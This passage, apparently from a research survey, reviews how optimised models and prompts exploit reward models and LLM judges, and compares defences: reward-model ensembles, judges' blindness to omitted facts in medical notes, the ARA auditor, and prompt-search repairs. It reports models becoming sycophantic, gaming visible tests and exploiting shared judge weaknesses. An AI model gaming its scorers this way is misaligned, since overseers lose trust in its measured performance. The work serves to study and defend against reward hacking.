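| Way of combining | Honest answer | Answer that fools one scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.70 | 0.02 |

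The misleading answer still ranks first by the mean, but not by the median or the penalised mean. If all five scorers overrate the answer equally, no way of combining their scores helps.

Eisenstein and colleagues tried all three methods, both in reinforcement learning on the weights and in best-of-n selection. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, and ensembles built from different copies of T5 outperformed those built from one copy. Some exploits survived because every member had the same weakness. Models rewarded for faithful summaries wrote them too short, models rewarded for summary quality wrote them too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

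Language-model judges can share weaknesses in the same way. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice errors in AI-written notes on medical consultations. Each of 495 pairs contained a correct note and a copy with one error. The copy left out a fact in 293 pairs and added or altered one in 202. The judge saw the transcript and rated one note at a time. Its score was the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed copy lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 50%.

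Eight versions of the judge scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% on missing ones. Running the same judge eight times and combining the answers raised the score on missing facts by an average of 3.6 points, which did not make the judge usable on single notes. A judge from a different model family had a similar weakness. Under two of the prompts, it scored 95% and 96% on added or altered facts but 55% and 68% on missing ones. With the better prompt, it flagged about 20% of the incomplete notes and few of the complete ones, which no version of the original judge had done. That judge also used some reasoning and the original did not, so the improvement may not come from the change of model family.

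A panel of these judges would therefore catch many invented facts but miss most omissions. If a prompt search used such a panel to improve a note-writing system, any instruction to leave out doubtful details would reduce the risk of a penalty for errors, while the omissions would barely lower the score. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example from training a model's weights, where the model's summaries became too short.

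Wahi leaves open whether ensembles and judge panels work inside a prompt search. He recommends testing whether exploits of one judge also fool the others, because high agreement within a panel may only mean that its members share errors. He also warns that a panel that reviews proposed edits cannot replace tests of the edited prompt's outputs, even when an edit only deletes exploitative instructions.

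### Repairing the scorer

Retraining a scorer on exploits found by a search directly corrects some of the scorer's errors. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compares this retraining with several other defences. Its experiments trained the weights of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they do not cover prompt search either.

The proposed method, ARA, starts with a contest between two models. A "hacker" learns to write responses that get high scores from a frozen reward model, while an "auditor" learns to tell them apart from good responses. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations instead of the text, and the hacker also earns reward for evading it. In ordinary training afterwards, the reward becomes

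$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward. This works only for positive rewards, because multiplying a negative one by a small number would raise it.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gives in when a user disagrees with a correct answer. Gaming is the share of programs that exploit visible tests instead of solving the problem. The last column gives the share of programs that pass hidden tests.

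| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

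Reinforcement learning without a defence raised sycophancy by 33.5 points. The ensemble, which averaged its members' scores, prevented about half of this rise, retraining the reward model prevented 73%, and ARA prevented 93%. All three were less effective against gaming: the ensemble prevented 31% of the rise, retraining 46%, and ARA 73%. The KL penalty reduced both exploits but also lowered helpfulness by 9 points and the hidden-test score by 2, as expected if it mostly acts like early stopping.

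The comparison between ARA and retraining is informative because both used the same hacker's responses. The paper attributes ARA's advantage to checking every response during training, whereas retraining repairs the reward model once and the language model can eventually get around the repair. The auditor also has access to information that is lost in the score. Among 500 good responses and 500 exploits that all had high rewards, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, reading only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, and the auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21.

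These results come from the group that designed the method, and GPT-4 decided which programs counted as gaming, though the hidden tests provide a more objective check. The auditor was also much worse at recognising unfamiliar exploits. An auditor trained on sycophancy transferred fairly well to excessive length but poorly to gaming. Using ARA in a prompt search would require access to the scorer's internal activations, which most commercial judges do not provide. The auditor also stays frozen once training begins, so a long search could exploit its errors.

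When the scorer is a language-model judge, the easiest repair is to rewrite its prompt. Fox and colleagues used GEPA to do this for judges that missed omissions. They based the reward on known errors in the consultation notes, so the prompt search used labels. They split the consultations into 45 for learning, 20 for accepting or rejecting new prompts and 47 for a final test.

One search started from a judge that checks the note against a list of facts. Its score on omissions rose by 5.2 points on the 20 acceptance consultations but was 2.3 points below the original prompt on the 47 new ones, with a 95% interval from −7.4 to +2.7. The gain on the acceptance consultations came from 8 wins against 3 losses, which chance could easily produce. A search that started from a judge with a single overall score gained 0.4 points on the new consultations, well within the noise.

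An earlier search shifted the judge's threshold for flagging notes without making it much better at detecting missing facts. Its winning prompt raised false alarms on 2 of 22 correct notes during development (9.1%), but on 49 of 224 judgements of correct notes in the full evaluation (21.9%). It flagged 23.0% of the incomplete notes in that evaluation, so a flag was almost no evidence that a fact was missing. Rewording the criteria by hand and changing the answer format also changed how often the judge flagged notes without making the flags much more accurate.

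The same winning prompt later became useful with its wording unchanged. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note, but the judge had been running with no reasoning and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. With room to reason, it flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the complete ones. A separate system that extracts the facts and then checks each one flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. Fox and colleagues settled the flagging rules for both after the fact, and both still miss most omissions. Even so, the improvement came from giving the judge something specific to look for, and the searches might have found it if the judge had been allowed to reason.

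No one in this study optimised a note-writing prompt against the repaired judges. Fox and colleagues identify a weakness that such a search could exploit. Both methods tend to fail when the note omits the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere.

### New inputs and new evaluators

The two failures need different checks. Testing on new consultations was enough to expose the failed GEPA searches, but scoring new contracts with the same judge would not have exposed the prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary.

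| Check | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs, same scorer | A prompt that has memorised or overfitted the examples | A shortcut that the scorer rewards on any input |
| Same inputs, new scorer | An exploit specific to the original scorer | Overfitting to the examples, and errors that both scorers share |
| New inputs, new scorer | Both overfitting and scorer-specific exploits | Errors that both scorers share |

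The usefulness of the check depends on the choice of new scorer. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate halves of the same preference data, then optimised against one and measured with the other. The two models' scores diverged as the language model moved away from its starting behaviour. But both reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data, so they probably shared errors, and the gap between their scores may have understated the hacking.

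Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger T5 reward model as their main evaluator. It was trained on the same preference data as the scorers it was checking, so they added a second evaluator, PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data. They presented each pair of responses in both orders and took the majority of repeated judgments to reduce the effect of position. A prompt search could do the same with little extra work, because it has to evaluate only the starting prompt and a few final candidates.

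A new evaluator can also lose its independence. Wahi notes that even an overall pass rate conveys information if the designer repeatedly uses it to decide which prompt to keep or when to stop. Choosing the best of 50 candidate prompts by a second classifier's score optimises against that classifier, so it favours prompts that the classifier overrates. The chosen prompt then needs checking with inputs and an evaluator that were not used to choose it. Wahi also advises reporting canary cases separately, because counting deliberately wrong answers would distort the measure of task quality.
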